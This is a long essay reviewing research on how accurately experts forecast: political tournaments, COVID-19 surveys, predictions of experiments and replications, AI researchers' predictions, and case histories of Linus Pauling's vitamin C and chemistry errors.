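The objection limits what the study shows about textbook knowledge, but it matters less for public disputes, which are mostly about things experts disagree on. Tetlock doesn't think people should ignore experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the book as a reason not to listen to experts about Brexit.

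### The origin of superforecasters

Tetlock's next project looked for good forecasters instead of testing established experts. In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, set up a tournament in which five teams competed to predict political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, planned to use 2,400 volunteers and to compare different ways of organising them. It trained some of them in probability and had some work in groups. After the first year it put the most accurate 2% into elite teams, whose members became known as superforecasters. Training, teamwork and the elite teams all improved accuracy.

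AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* collects statements that the project beat its university rivals by 30% to 70%. It also reportedly beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25% or 30%. AI Impacts takes these percentages to be reductions in Brier score, so a 30% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.14.

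This is strong evidence that choosing forecasters by past accuracy can work better than choosing them by profession, at least for political questions of this kind. However, the project combined many people's forecasts statistically, so its margin over the market doesn't show how much better a typical superforecaster is than a typical analyst.

Recchia and colleagues describe an analysis by Mandel and Barnes of more than 3,500 forecasts from intelligence analysts' real reports, which found that the analysts were systematically underconfident. One plausible reason is that analysts must answer for their mistakes, which television pundits rarely have to do.

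### Social scientists and social trends

Political events often depend on one person's decision, so social scientists might do better at forecasting gradual trends in their own subjects. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a large group of researchers including the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested this in two tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In the first, 86 teams of scientists received about three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties and racial bias. The teams made forecasts for each month from May 2020 to April 2021, and 802 members of the public did the same with the same data. In the second, 120 teams, many of them new, forecast the last six months of that period using more recent data.

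Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on four of the 12 measures, but a further statistical analysis found substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction. The researchers also compared the scientists' forecasts with those of three mechanical methods: a historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. The scientists beat all three on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. Their errors on polarisation in the second tournament were about twice as large as those of the straight-line trend.

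The pandemic made the first tournament unusually hard because the teams had almost no data on its effects. Forecasts for the same six months were significantly better when teams had newer data. But the same shock affected forecasts by the public and by the mechanical methods, so it does not explain why scientific training helped so little.

Teams were slightly more accurate if a member had published research on the topic, but this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Experience in earlier forecasting tournaments explained about 1%. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament these teams did no better than the public. Teams that used the historical data did better, so social scientists' training seems to have helped more when it led them to use the data.

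Past accuracy was a useful but not very strong guide to later accuracy. On 11 of the 12 measures, teams that did better in the first tournament tended to do better in the second. Yet only one of the top forecasters from the first tournament was among the winners of the second.

### COVID-19: better than the public and still overconfident

Recchia and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for experts. In April 2020 they surveyed 2,086 members of the British public and 140 British experts, who were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, with some epidemiologists. Participants answered four questions about the pandemic up to the end of the year and gave a range for each answer that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. The table gives the middle estimate in each group. "Numerate laypeople" are those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

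| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| **Average number of ranges, out of 4, containing the outcome** | **3 if calibrated** | **1.8** | **0.7** | **0.5** |

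The experts were closer than non-experts on all four questions and much better calibrated, but their 75% ranges still contained the outcome less than half the time. A listener in April 2020 should have preferred an expert's estimate to a non-expert's, but treated the expert's range as much too narrow.

The experts' advantage was greatest on the death rates per infection, perhaps because they had seen early published estimates. Forecasting the number of deaths took more foresight because it depended on how far the virus would spread. The experts were only modestly better at this, with a typical expert off by a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.3 for a typical numerate layperson. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers recruited the experts through social media and the four questions overlap.

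Specialists in infectious disease made similar mistakes. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of disease modellers between February and May 2020. Recchia and colleagues recount that in one mid-March survey, 18 modellers predicted how many cases the United States would report by 29 March. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, higher than the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had thought plausible. Experts can also be too pessimistic, as in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which killed fewer people than experts had predicted.

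It is less clear whether such experts beat practised forecasters. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that users of the forecasting website Metaculus outperformed disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But in early May 2020, the experts' middle estimate of American COVID-19 deaths that year was 256,000 and that of Metaculus users was 197,000. The official count was 379,705, so the experts were closer. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared people's forecasts of influenza and COVID-19 with those of mathematical models. People tended to predict case numbers better than the models did, but in the two COVID-19 studies their pooled forecasts of deaths were worse than the models' pooled forecasts. Counting only the self-declared experts did not change these results.

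### Claims with no date or probability

Researchers in all these studies made people commit to numbers, which experts often don't do in public. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that foreign policy officials often try to avoid assessing uncertainty, and that this leads to worse decisions.

Vague claims are hard to refute. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of Tetlock's book, describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq responded when no weapons of mass destruction turned up. Some said the weapons would still appear or had gone to Syria. Others said overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make. Claims about what would have happened without the invasion are even harder to check, because nobody can observe it.

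Tetlock's method therefore measures what people believe when they have to be specific, which may differ from the impression they give in public. This difference is especially important for foxes. A reader commenting on Caplan's 2007 Econlib post complained that foxes qualify their statements so much that they can hardly be wrong. That complaint doesn't apply to Tetlock's scores, because foxes had to divide ten points like everyone else, but it is fair when a columnist writes that AI "may" transform medicine. Events could at least refute a hedgehog's claim that AI will never diagnose patients as well as doctors.

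Scores on precise questions still provide some evidence about a person's vaguer forecasts. LeCompte reports that people who did well on short-range questions also tended to do well on long-range ones and on subjects outside their specialties. But all of those questions had checkable outcomes, and the studies did not test whether good forecasters are also better judges of conceptual claims, such as whether machines really understand.

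A listener can add a date to a vague forecast, but then whether the forecast counts as right depends on the date the listener chooses. A 2005 warning of a coming financial crash was wrong if it covered one year and right if it covered three. Gardner and Tetlock propose that people on both sides of a dispute agree beforehand on the outcomes they expect and on what would make them admit they were wrong.

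## Experiments and reviews: how well researchers judge findings in their own field

Predicting the results of experiments avoids many of the problems with political forecasts. The result is usually a number, it arrives fairly soon, and researchers can make predictions about the subject they work on. Any value credentials have is therefore more likely to be visible here than in world politics.

### The button-pressing experiment

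In *Predicting Experimental Results*, a 2017 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018, DellaVigna and Pope asked academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull task. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, 9,861 workers spent ten minutes pressing the "a" and "b" keys in turn and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received a dollar. Each of the 18 groups, with about 550 workers apiece, read instructions with a different final paragraph. Some workers could earn a bonus of one, four or ten cents per 100 points, for example, while others earned money for charity or read a comparison with their peers.

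DellaVigna and Pope then wrote to 314 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists. They gave these academics the average scores of three groups (no bonus, one cent and ten cents) and asked them to predict the averages of the other 15. Complete forecasts came from 208 of the academics, 147 doctoral students in economics, 160 business students, 158 undergraduates and 762 Mechanical Turk workers. All could win prizes for accuracy.

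The academics' forecasts were very accurate when averaged together, but much less accurate individually. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and was off by 93 points on average, or about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics were off by 169 points on average, and only 4% of them beat the group's average forecast overall. About 37% beat it on any one question, but they were rarely the same people each time. Averaging the forecasts of five academics picked at random reduced the error to 114 points, and averaging 20 reduced it to 99.

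Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The least-cited third of the academics was the most accurate, although the academics had expected the most-cited among them to do better. These differences remained after accounting for time and effort spent on the survey, so rushing by the more eminent academics does not explain them. Psychologists and economists of various kinds were about equally accurate. Academics who had written a paper on the motive tested in a particular group predicted that group's score no better than their colleagues did, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 5%.

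The academics were more accurate than people outside the field. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the academics, business students were clearly less accurate, and the Mechanical Turk workers were off by about 270 points. Doctoral students did about as well as the academics, so most of the benefit of training seems to come early, as Camerer and Johnson found with clinicians.

The academics' advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope scored only the order in which people ranked the 15 incentives. Undergraduates, business students and Mechanical Turk workers ranked them as well as the academics did, and the workers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the academics. The workers had consistently guessed too low, perhaps because the survey sliders started on the left. This made their numerical forecasts less accurate but didn't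 affect their ranking, which is all a manager needs to choose between two incentives.

A short track record was a better guide to forecasters' accuracy than a CV. Forecasters could work out the effect of the four-cent bonus fairly well from the results for one cent and ten cents, and those who did were more accurate on the other questions. DellaVigna and Pope used this one answer, with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out a fifth of the students, and this group beat the academics by about 15%. The same method did little to identify better forecasters among the academics.

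Pressing keys is an artificial task, and the forecasters spent only minutes on it. DellaVigna and Pope think experts might have a bigger advantage where institutional details matter, as in health insurance. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) covers a much wider range, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which have results. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the project's field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Forecasters also overestimated how well treatments would work. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports the same bias among behavioural scientists, whose predictions were no better than simple rules and often worse.

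### When averaging fails

Averaging removes the errors that differ from person to person but not the ones people share. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, then the error of the average of *N* forecasts has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

As *N* grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, but ρ remains. Averaging *N* forecasters reduces error only as much as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the button-pressing experiment, most of the error was specific to individual forecasters, so averaging worked well.

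In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 specialists tried to predict the winners of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and counts which does better. Individually they were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote did no better, picking the winner in 24 of the 50 tests. Their answers had a correlation of 0.54, so the 15 of them were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent experts. They had all learned the same folk wisdom about web pages, which didn't help them predict these results.

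The same formula applies to lists of eminent people who agree, such as the one Marcus drew up after Sutton's interview. Agreement among ten researchers is strong evidence for a conclusion if they reached it from separate experiments, but the other nine may add little to the first if they mostly read the same papers and persuaded one another.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Replicating a study means repeating it with new data, usually with more participants. Before several large replication projects announced their results, researchers predicted those results in surveys and prediction markets. Traders in these markets could buy a contract that paid one token if a study replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.70 roughly meant a 70% forecast that the study would replicate.

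Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings, in *Predicting replicability*. The first was Dreber and colleagues' market on psychology papers. In the table, a market or survey is right if it gave the actual outcome the higher probability. The last column shows the score for predicting the same outcome every time, if that outcome turned out to be the more common one.

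| Findings from | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Two economics journals | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| **All four projects** | **103** | **49%** | **73%** | **66%** | **51%** |

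Researchers did better than chance overall, and very well on the *Science* and *Nature* papers. But they overestimated how many findings would replicate. The average market price implied 63%, and the actual figure was 49%. In the first psychology project, predicting that every study would fail to replicate would have been more accurate than the survey, though not more accurate than the market.

It is less clear that researchers needed their training to predict which findings would replicate. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, describe a study in which 233 laypeople judged 27 findings from two of the same projects. They were right 59% of the time after reading a short description, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. That is about as accurate as the researchers'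 surveys, although the two groups judged different sets of findings. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) presents a statistical measure that predicts replication with almost perfect calibration, and offers it as a cheap substitute for prediction markets. A good part of the skill is therefore noticing weak evidence, which people can learn to do without a doctorate in the subject.

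Marcoci and colleagues ran their own test on COVID-19 papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. People with experience evaluating social science correctly classified 61% of the claims that the team later tried to replicate, compared with 69% for beginners. With only 29 replications, the difference could easily be due to chance. They also report an earlier project in which researchers used a prediction market and a survey to predict the results of 22 tests of whether established theories would hold in a new setting. Both methods were right half the time, no better than chance.

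### Cancer researchers and their own subject

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 cancer researchers about six prominent mouse experiments that another team was repeating (*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, 2017). On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance that the effect would be at least as large as in the original. Five of the repeats had results when the paper was published, and none had found a statistically significant effect or an effect as large as the original.

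The researchers' average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.55 on the significance question and 0.40 on both questions together. A forecast of 75% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.56. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and only about a fifth of the researchers did better than that.

Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers they have written, were somewhat more accurate. Those whose own work was closest to an experiment were less accurate about it, averaging 0.61 on significance against 0.52 for the others (lower is better), though that difference is borderline. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers did worse than the experts on significance and about as well on the size of the effect. More confident people tended to do worse.

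All five repeats failed, so anyone who predicted failure would have scored well. The study therefore shows that cancer researchers were too optimistic about these experiments, but it can't show who can tell sound findings from unsound ones. Highly cited researchers may have scored better only because they were more pessimistic, perhaps from experience. Only 6% of invited researchers took part. Critics also argued that some of the repeats were flawed. If so, the researchers may have judged the original findings correctly but underestimated how hard they would be to reproduce.

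Even so, having worked on the exact topic gave no advantage in this study or in either of DellaVigna's. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that specialists concentrate on the details of the experiment and neglect how often experiments of that kind fail. For example, someone who knows exactly how a drug is supposed to work may expect it to succeed and overlook how often similar drugs fail.

### How often medical claims fail later tests

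Reviews of medical research measure how often later studies confirm published claims. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, started with 115 articles published in leading medical journals between 1990 and 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 49 were original studies of a treatment or preventive measure, and 45 of the 49 concluded that it worked. Ioannidis then compared those 45 claims with later studies that were larger or better designed. The later studies contradicted seven of the claims (16%), found smaller effects for another seven (16%), and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly tested the other 11.

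One of the contradicted studies followed 48,470 women and found 44% fewer coronary events among those taking hormone therapy after the menopause. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, later found that the hormones raised the risk of coronary events by 29%. Two very large observational studies and a trial of 2,002 patients had also supported vitamin E, unlike Pauling's vitamin C, which went against medical opinion. A larger trial then found no benefit for the heart from vitamin E.

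To test whether highly cited papers were more reliable, Ioannidis matched each of the 49 with a less-cited paper from the same journal and year. Of the 38 matched papers that reported a benefit, later studies contradicted two and found weaker effects for eight. That is 26% in all, compared with 31% for the highly cited papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Study design predicted reliability much better than citations did. Five of the six highly cited studies without randomisation were later contradicted or followed by studies that found weaker effects, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. Those nine trials were also much smaller, with a median of 624 patients against 2,165 for the other randomised trials.

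In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to find established practices that were no better than the practices they had replaced or than doing less. According to HospiMedica, 363 articles tested a practice already in use. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

Advisory Board (2013) reported this as meaning that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. But the 40% is a share of the practices that researchers chose to test and that one journal chose to publish. The choice of denominator changes the figure a great deal:

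| What failed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 claims contradicted (Ioannidis) | 45 highly cited claims that a treatment works | 16% |
| 14 claims contradicted or too strong (Ioannidis) | the same 45 | 31% |
| The same 14 | the 34 that faced a proper later test | 41% |
| 146 practices reversed (Prasad and colleagues) | 363 articles testing a current practice | 40% |
| The same 146 | all 1,344 articles on any practice, new or old | 11% |

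None of these figures measures the share of expert claims that are false, because researchers mostly retest what they have some reason to doubt. Suppose doctors hold 1,000 beliefs, of which 100 are false, and researchers test 60 of the false ones and 90 of the true ones. Then 40% of the tests will overturn a belief, although only 10% of the beliefs are false. The figures can also understate that share, because nobody tests a false belief that nobody questions.

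A later study can also be wrong, as Ioannidis acknowledges, or may have involved different patients. A failed treatment does not necessarily mean that an expert made a false statement. Benjamin and colleagues note that about 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials never receive approval in the United States, but a company that tests a drug with a one in ten chance of success may have judged the odds correctly.

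The social sciences have a broader sample. According to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), a programme called SCORE assessed 3,900 published claims and tested some of them. About half of the sufficiently large replications found a significant effect again, though it was usually much smaller than the original. This rate covers only single published results, and experts also make many statements that rest on hundreds of results or on none.

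### Settled knowledge and open questions in AI

Caplan argued against Tetlock that experts might do much better on questions their field had settled. *SciPredict* (2026) comes close to testing this in the natural sciences. Experts predicted the outcomes of experiments and judged whether each outcome was predictable without running the experiment. They were right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

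So these scientists could tell which questions existing knowledge would answer. That is hard to reconcile with the cancer study and *Forecasting Social Science*, where greater confidence went with worse forecasts. One possible reason is that people think about the state of the field when asked whether an outcome is predictable, but about their own answer when asked how sure they are. Another is that chemistry and physics have firmer theory than tumour biology or social science. Either way, it makes sense to ask an expert whether anyone could know the answer yet.

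In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test to 25 AI researchers who specialize in language processing. The researchers had written about 19 papers each on average. They saw pairs of ideas from recent papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and judged which had worked better in experiments. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs. Counting only the best performer on each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those people only after seeing the results. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4%.

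With so few pairs, chance alone could move these percentages by about 15 points either way. The pairs came from published papers, which probably left out most of the ideas that any specialist would have dismissed. No laypeople took part, so the study doesn't show whether the specialists knew more than the public. But even as a group, people with good credentials had trouble predicting the next result in their own field.

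People did better on broader questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), participants read a packet of evidence and then answered yes-or-no questions about advances in AI, and 73% of their answers were right. Many of the advances had already happened by then. Participants were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the news.

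AI has some settled knowledge, such as the mathematics of how training adjusts a network, and a specialist who corrects a newspaper on that is very likely to be right. But when Sutton predicts that larger LLMs still won't learn on the job, he is forecasting the results of experiments that nobody has run, and on questions like that even a group of specialists may do no better than chance. Medicine has many treatments that have survived decades of trials, while many claims about AI concern systems that are only a year or two old and that companies will replace before anyone has repeated the original test. A professor of AI may therefore be as learned as a professor of medicine but have much less settled knowledge to draw on.

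## Case histories: Linus Pauling and other eminent scientists who were wrong

People who distrust appeals to credentials often cite Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Peace Prize for 1962, then spent his last decades promoting vitamin C. Unlike averages from forecasting studies, a case like his can show in detail how a very able scientist came to believe something false and why he kept believing it. Accounts of his case usually omit that some of his critics also made serious mistakes, and that two of his own worst errors were in chemistry.

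### Vitamin C and the common cold

Pauling's interest in vitamin C grew out of an earlier success. He had discovered that sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease, comes from a defect in a molecule. Collins and Pinch recount in *Dr. Golem* that he then reasoned that all humans suffer from another inherited defect. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but our ancestors lost the ability, so he thought nearly everyone was short of it.

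In his 1970 book *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, Pauling argued that taking a gram or more of vitamin C a day could prevent colds and make them milder. He relied heavily on a 1961 trial by Ritzel at a children's ski school in the Swiss Alps, where children taking a gram a day had 45% fewer colds than those taking a placebo. He also combined the results of four trials, in one of the first meta-analyses in medicine, and found that chance was very unlikely to explain the benefit. According to the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2009), Pauling proposed that a gram a day would cut colds by 45% for most people, the same reduction as in the ski school trial.

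The book led other researchers to run dozens of trials. *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (Hemilä and Chalker, 2013) pooled the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. In the general population, people who took at least 0.2 grams a day were only 3% less likely to catch a cold during a trial, and the true reduction could be zero. If 50 out of 100 people on a placebo caught a cold, 48 or 49 out of 100 on vitamin C would.

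But in five trials, including Ritzel's, with a total of 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises, vitamin C halved the risk of colds. Pauling had probably found a real effect in people under heavy physical stress and wrongly extended it to everyone.

Daily vitamin C also shortened colds slightly, by 8% in adults and 14% in children. For a week-long cold, that is about 13 hours for an adult and a day for a child. People who started taking it after their symptoms began got no consistent benefit.

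### The defence of Pauling

The same two researchers later took Pauling's side against the medical profession. Hemilä and Chalker (2022), in *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, blame three papers from 1975 for convincing doctors that vitamin C does nothing for colds. Thomas Chalmers, a leading authority on clinical trials, was an author of two of them, and the famous medical statistician Paul Meier was an author of the third.

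Chalmers reviewed earlier trials and calculated that vitamin C shortened colds by only 0.11 days. His main table listed 89 people in the placebo group of one trial, but 43 of them had taken vitamin C. When Hemilä corrected this and other errors and kept only the trials that used at least a gram a day, as Pauling had recommended, the figure rose to 0.93 days. By then the American Medical Association had relied on Chalmers's review for a 1987 statement that there was "no reliable evidence" that large doses prevent or shorten colds.

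The trial with the mislabelled placebo group was Chalmers's own, at the US National Institutes of Health. People on the highest dose had colds 17% shorter than those on placebo. His team put the difference down to the placebo effect, because some participants had tasted their capsules and guessed what was in them. But the analysis behind this explanation left out 105 of the 249 colds.

Pauling, a chemist, was closer to the truth about how long colds last than the specialists in clinical trials who corrected him. But Hemilä and Chalker are committed advocates of vitamin C, and they also wrote the Cochrane review, so their two papers are not independent evidence. Their claim that later trials "supported Pauling's conclusions" is too generous. Their own review cites a pooled analysis of the six largest trials that used a gram or more a day, which found no effect on how many colds people caught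 and, in their words, "refuted" his proposal for the general population.

### The cancer patients at Vale of Leven

Ewan Cameron, a surgeon at the Vale of Leven Hospital in Scotland, wrote to Pauling in 1971 about giving large doses of vitamin C to dying cancer patients. Cameron had seven weeks of data on 11 patients but, Collins and Pinch report, was already suggesting that "we could soon cure cancer". Randomised trials were less common in Britain than in America, and Cameron later explained in *Vitamin C and Cancer* that a surgeon working alone in a fairly small hospital would have needed a decade or more to find enough similar patients for one. Cameron and Pauling used old hospital records for comparison instead.

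Cameron and Pauling (1976), in *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer*, compared 100 terminal patients who had received vitamin C with 1,000 who had not. The treated patients usually got ten grams a day through a drip for about ten days and then by mouth. Each had ten controls of the same sex, with the same kind of cancer and, with some exceptions, within five years of the same age. The treated patients lived an average of 204 days after doctors judged their cancer untreatable, and the controls lived 50. Cameron and Pauling concluded that vitamin C made such patients live about four times as long. They also surmised that starting earlier might raise a patient's life expectancy, for example from five years to twenty.

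Cabanillas (2010), in *Vitamin C and Cancer*, credits William DeWys with finding the flaw. Doctors had declared the treated patients terminal much sooner after diagnosis than the controls, so the count of their survival days started earlier. Suppose two patients both die 250 days after diagnosis. If doctors declare one terminal after 50 days and the other after 200, the first survives for 200 days after that declaration and the second for 50. The first appears to have lived four times as long, although no treatment had any effect.

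The paper's methods suggest how this could have happened. For treated patients, survival was counted from when at least two doctors agreed that conventional treatment could no longer help. For the controls, another doctor looked for a starting date in the records, which could be the patient's final admission for terminal care. That admission is likely to be close to death, and nobody knows it is final until afterwards. The doctor who chose the controls didn't know how long the treated patients had lived, which was a sensible precaution against favouritism but didn't make the starting dates comparable.

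A comparison at a Japanese hospital, *Prolongation of survival times of terminal cancer patients* (1982), found an even larger difference in survival, with 246 days for patients on high doses and 43 for those on low doses. It also measured survival from when doctors designated patients as terminal, so it could have repeated the Scottish error.

### The two Mayo Clinic trials

After years of pressure from Pauling, the US National Cancer Institute asked Charles Moertel, a cancer specialist at the Mayo Clinic, to run a randomised trial. In *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (1979), Creagan, Moertel and colleagues compared 60 patients with advanced cancer who took ten grams of vitamin C a day with 63 who took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the vitamin. Median survival was about seven weeks, and the two groups' survival curves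 were almost identical.

Pauling objected that most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which he believed damaged the immune defences that vitamin C was supposed to strengthen. He had raised this objection while Moertel was still planning the trial. The Linus Pauling Institute's *Linus Pauling Rebuts New Mayo Study on Vitamin C* (1979) quotes an August 1978 letter in which he warned Moertel that a trial with such patients "cannot be described as repeating the work of Cameron". The Mayo paper also wrongly reported that half of Cameron's patients had received chemotherapy, when only 4% had. Moertel accepted the correction, but too late to change the paper before it was printed.

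The second trial tested Pauling's objection directly. *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (Moertel, Fleming and colleagues, 1985) compared vitamin C with a placebo in 100 patients with advanced bowel cancer, none of whom had received chemotherapy. The vitamin again made no difference to survival or to how quickly the disease got worse.

Pauling then raised new objections. The Mayo patients had stopped taking vitamin C when their tumours grew, after a median of two and a half months, whereas Cameron's patients had kept taking it until they died. Stopping early could have hidden a later benefit, but it doesn't explain why the disease progressed just as fast while patients were still taking it. Pauling and Cameron also suspected that some patients on the placebo were secretly taking vitamin C. The Mayo team had checked the urine of only six of them, and at least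 one was excreting far more than normal. This is a fair criticism of the checks, but it is weak evidence that enough placebo patients took vitamin C to hide a large effect.

Collins and Pinch argue that experiments alone could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as a competent test. They think the Mayo trials never ruled out Pauling's more modest claim that vitamin C could control cancer without curing it. They are right about a small benefit, which trials of about 100 patients can easily miss. But if vitamin C had made patients live four times as long, median survival in the first trial would have been around 28 weeks instead of seven, a difference too large to miss.

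By 1986 Pauling was claiming less. In a published debate, *A proposition* (Pauling and Moertel, 1986), he argued that vitamin C alongside conventional treatment improved most patients' health and somewhat increased their survival time. He was no more willing to accept the Mayo results. In an April 1985 letter to the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted in Richards (1991), he called the second Mayo paper fraudulent and said that continued silence would suggest the editor was part of a "conspiracy to suppress the truth".

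Pauling also had a personal reason to believe in the treatment. His wife, Ava, took large doses of vitamin C after an operation for stomach cancer and died in 1981, five years after her diagnosis. Pauling regarded this as a success because, by official statistics, she had a 13% chance of living that long. A 1995 New York Review of Books essay on a biography of Pauling described the same case as a conspicuous failure, but one patient's survival can't show whether the treatment worked.

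### Vitamin C through a drip

An editorial accompanying the second Mayo trial wrongly praised it for giving vitamin C by the same route as Cameron and Pauling. The Mayo patients took it only by mouth, while Cameron's had started with an intravenous drip. The route matters because the gut limits how much vitamin C the body absorbs. *Ascorbate as a Co-Factor for Fe- and 2-Oxoglutarate Dependent Dioxygenases* reports that a drip can produce blood levels 100 times higher than oral doses.

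The results with vitamin C drips are mixed. Cabanillas describes two early trials, with 24 and 18 patients, in which nobody's tumour responded. *The Effect of Vitamin C (Ascorbic Acid) in the Treatment of Patients*, a systematic review, found ten studies of survival, most of them favourable. Only four were randomised. Two of those were favourable, and one of the two found a difference small enough to be due to chance. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, reports that in a 2024 randomised trial at the University of Iowa, adding vitamin C drips to chemotherapy doubled average survival in advanced pancreatic cancer. The researchers stopped that trial early because the results were so good. Trials stopped for this reason tend to exaggerate the benefit, so the trial needs repeating.

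In The New Daily's *Vitamin C and cancer* (2026), Justin Stebbing, a professor of biomedical sciences, calls Pauling "partly right" and credits him with sensing that high intravenous doses would behave differently. But Stebbing also writes that neither side noticed that the Mayo trials had used only tablets. Pauling thought vitamin C strengthened the body's resistance, whereas the main explanation researchers now study is that very high doses help produce hydrogen peroxide, which damages cancer cells. If intravenous vitamin C turns out to work, Pauling will deserve credit for drawing attention to the vitamin, but much less for understanding what it does.

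| Claim about vitamin C | What later studies found |
|---|---|
| A daily dose prevents colds in most people | Failed: about 3% fewer people caught a cold |
| A daily dose prevents colds in people under extreme physical stress | Supported: half the risk, in five small trials |
| A daily dose shortens colds | Supported, but the effect is small: 8% in adults, 14% in children |
| Taking it after a cold starts helps | No consistent effect |
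| Ten grams a day makes terminal cancer patients live four times as long | Failed in both Mayo trials, which used oral doses |
| High doses through a drip help cancer patients live longer | Unsettled: the trials are small and disagree |

### Pauling's errors in chemistry

Pauling made serious mistakes within chemistry too, although the lesson usually drawn from vitamin C is that he went wrong when he left the field. In 1953 he published a model of DNA with three strands, the same year that James Watson and Francis Crick published the correct one with two. Working out the structures of large molecules was what Pauling did best, yet his model contained an elementary chemical mistake, which Watson later described in *The Double Helix*. Pauling had attached hydrogen atoms to the phosphate groups, which would normally lose them in water, so his "nucleic acid" was not really an acid.

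The New York Review of Books attributes the error to Pauling's attachment to his own model. Such attachment had served him well a few years earlier. His helical model of the protein keratin did not quite fit the X-ray measurements, so he held it back for two years, until better measurements showed that he was right. A scientist with that experience has some reason to trust a beautiful model over data that don't fit it, but no simple way of knowing when to give the model up.

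Pauling's other famous error within his field concerned quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never exactly repeats. Dan Shechtman observed one in 1982, in an alloy that produced a pattern of spots whose symmetry was impossible for a crystal, according to textbooks. Pauling, who had started his career determining crystal structures with X-rays, insisted that ordinary crystals growing together in different directions had produced the pattern. He was still sending out papers arguing this shortly before he died in 1994. Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery.

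Errors within a field may be easier to correct, because colleagues have the data and skills to check them. Pauling accepted the double helix within months of its publication. But he never accepted that quasicrystals exist, even though other crystallographers had shown him plenty of evidence.

### Kelvin and Montagnier

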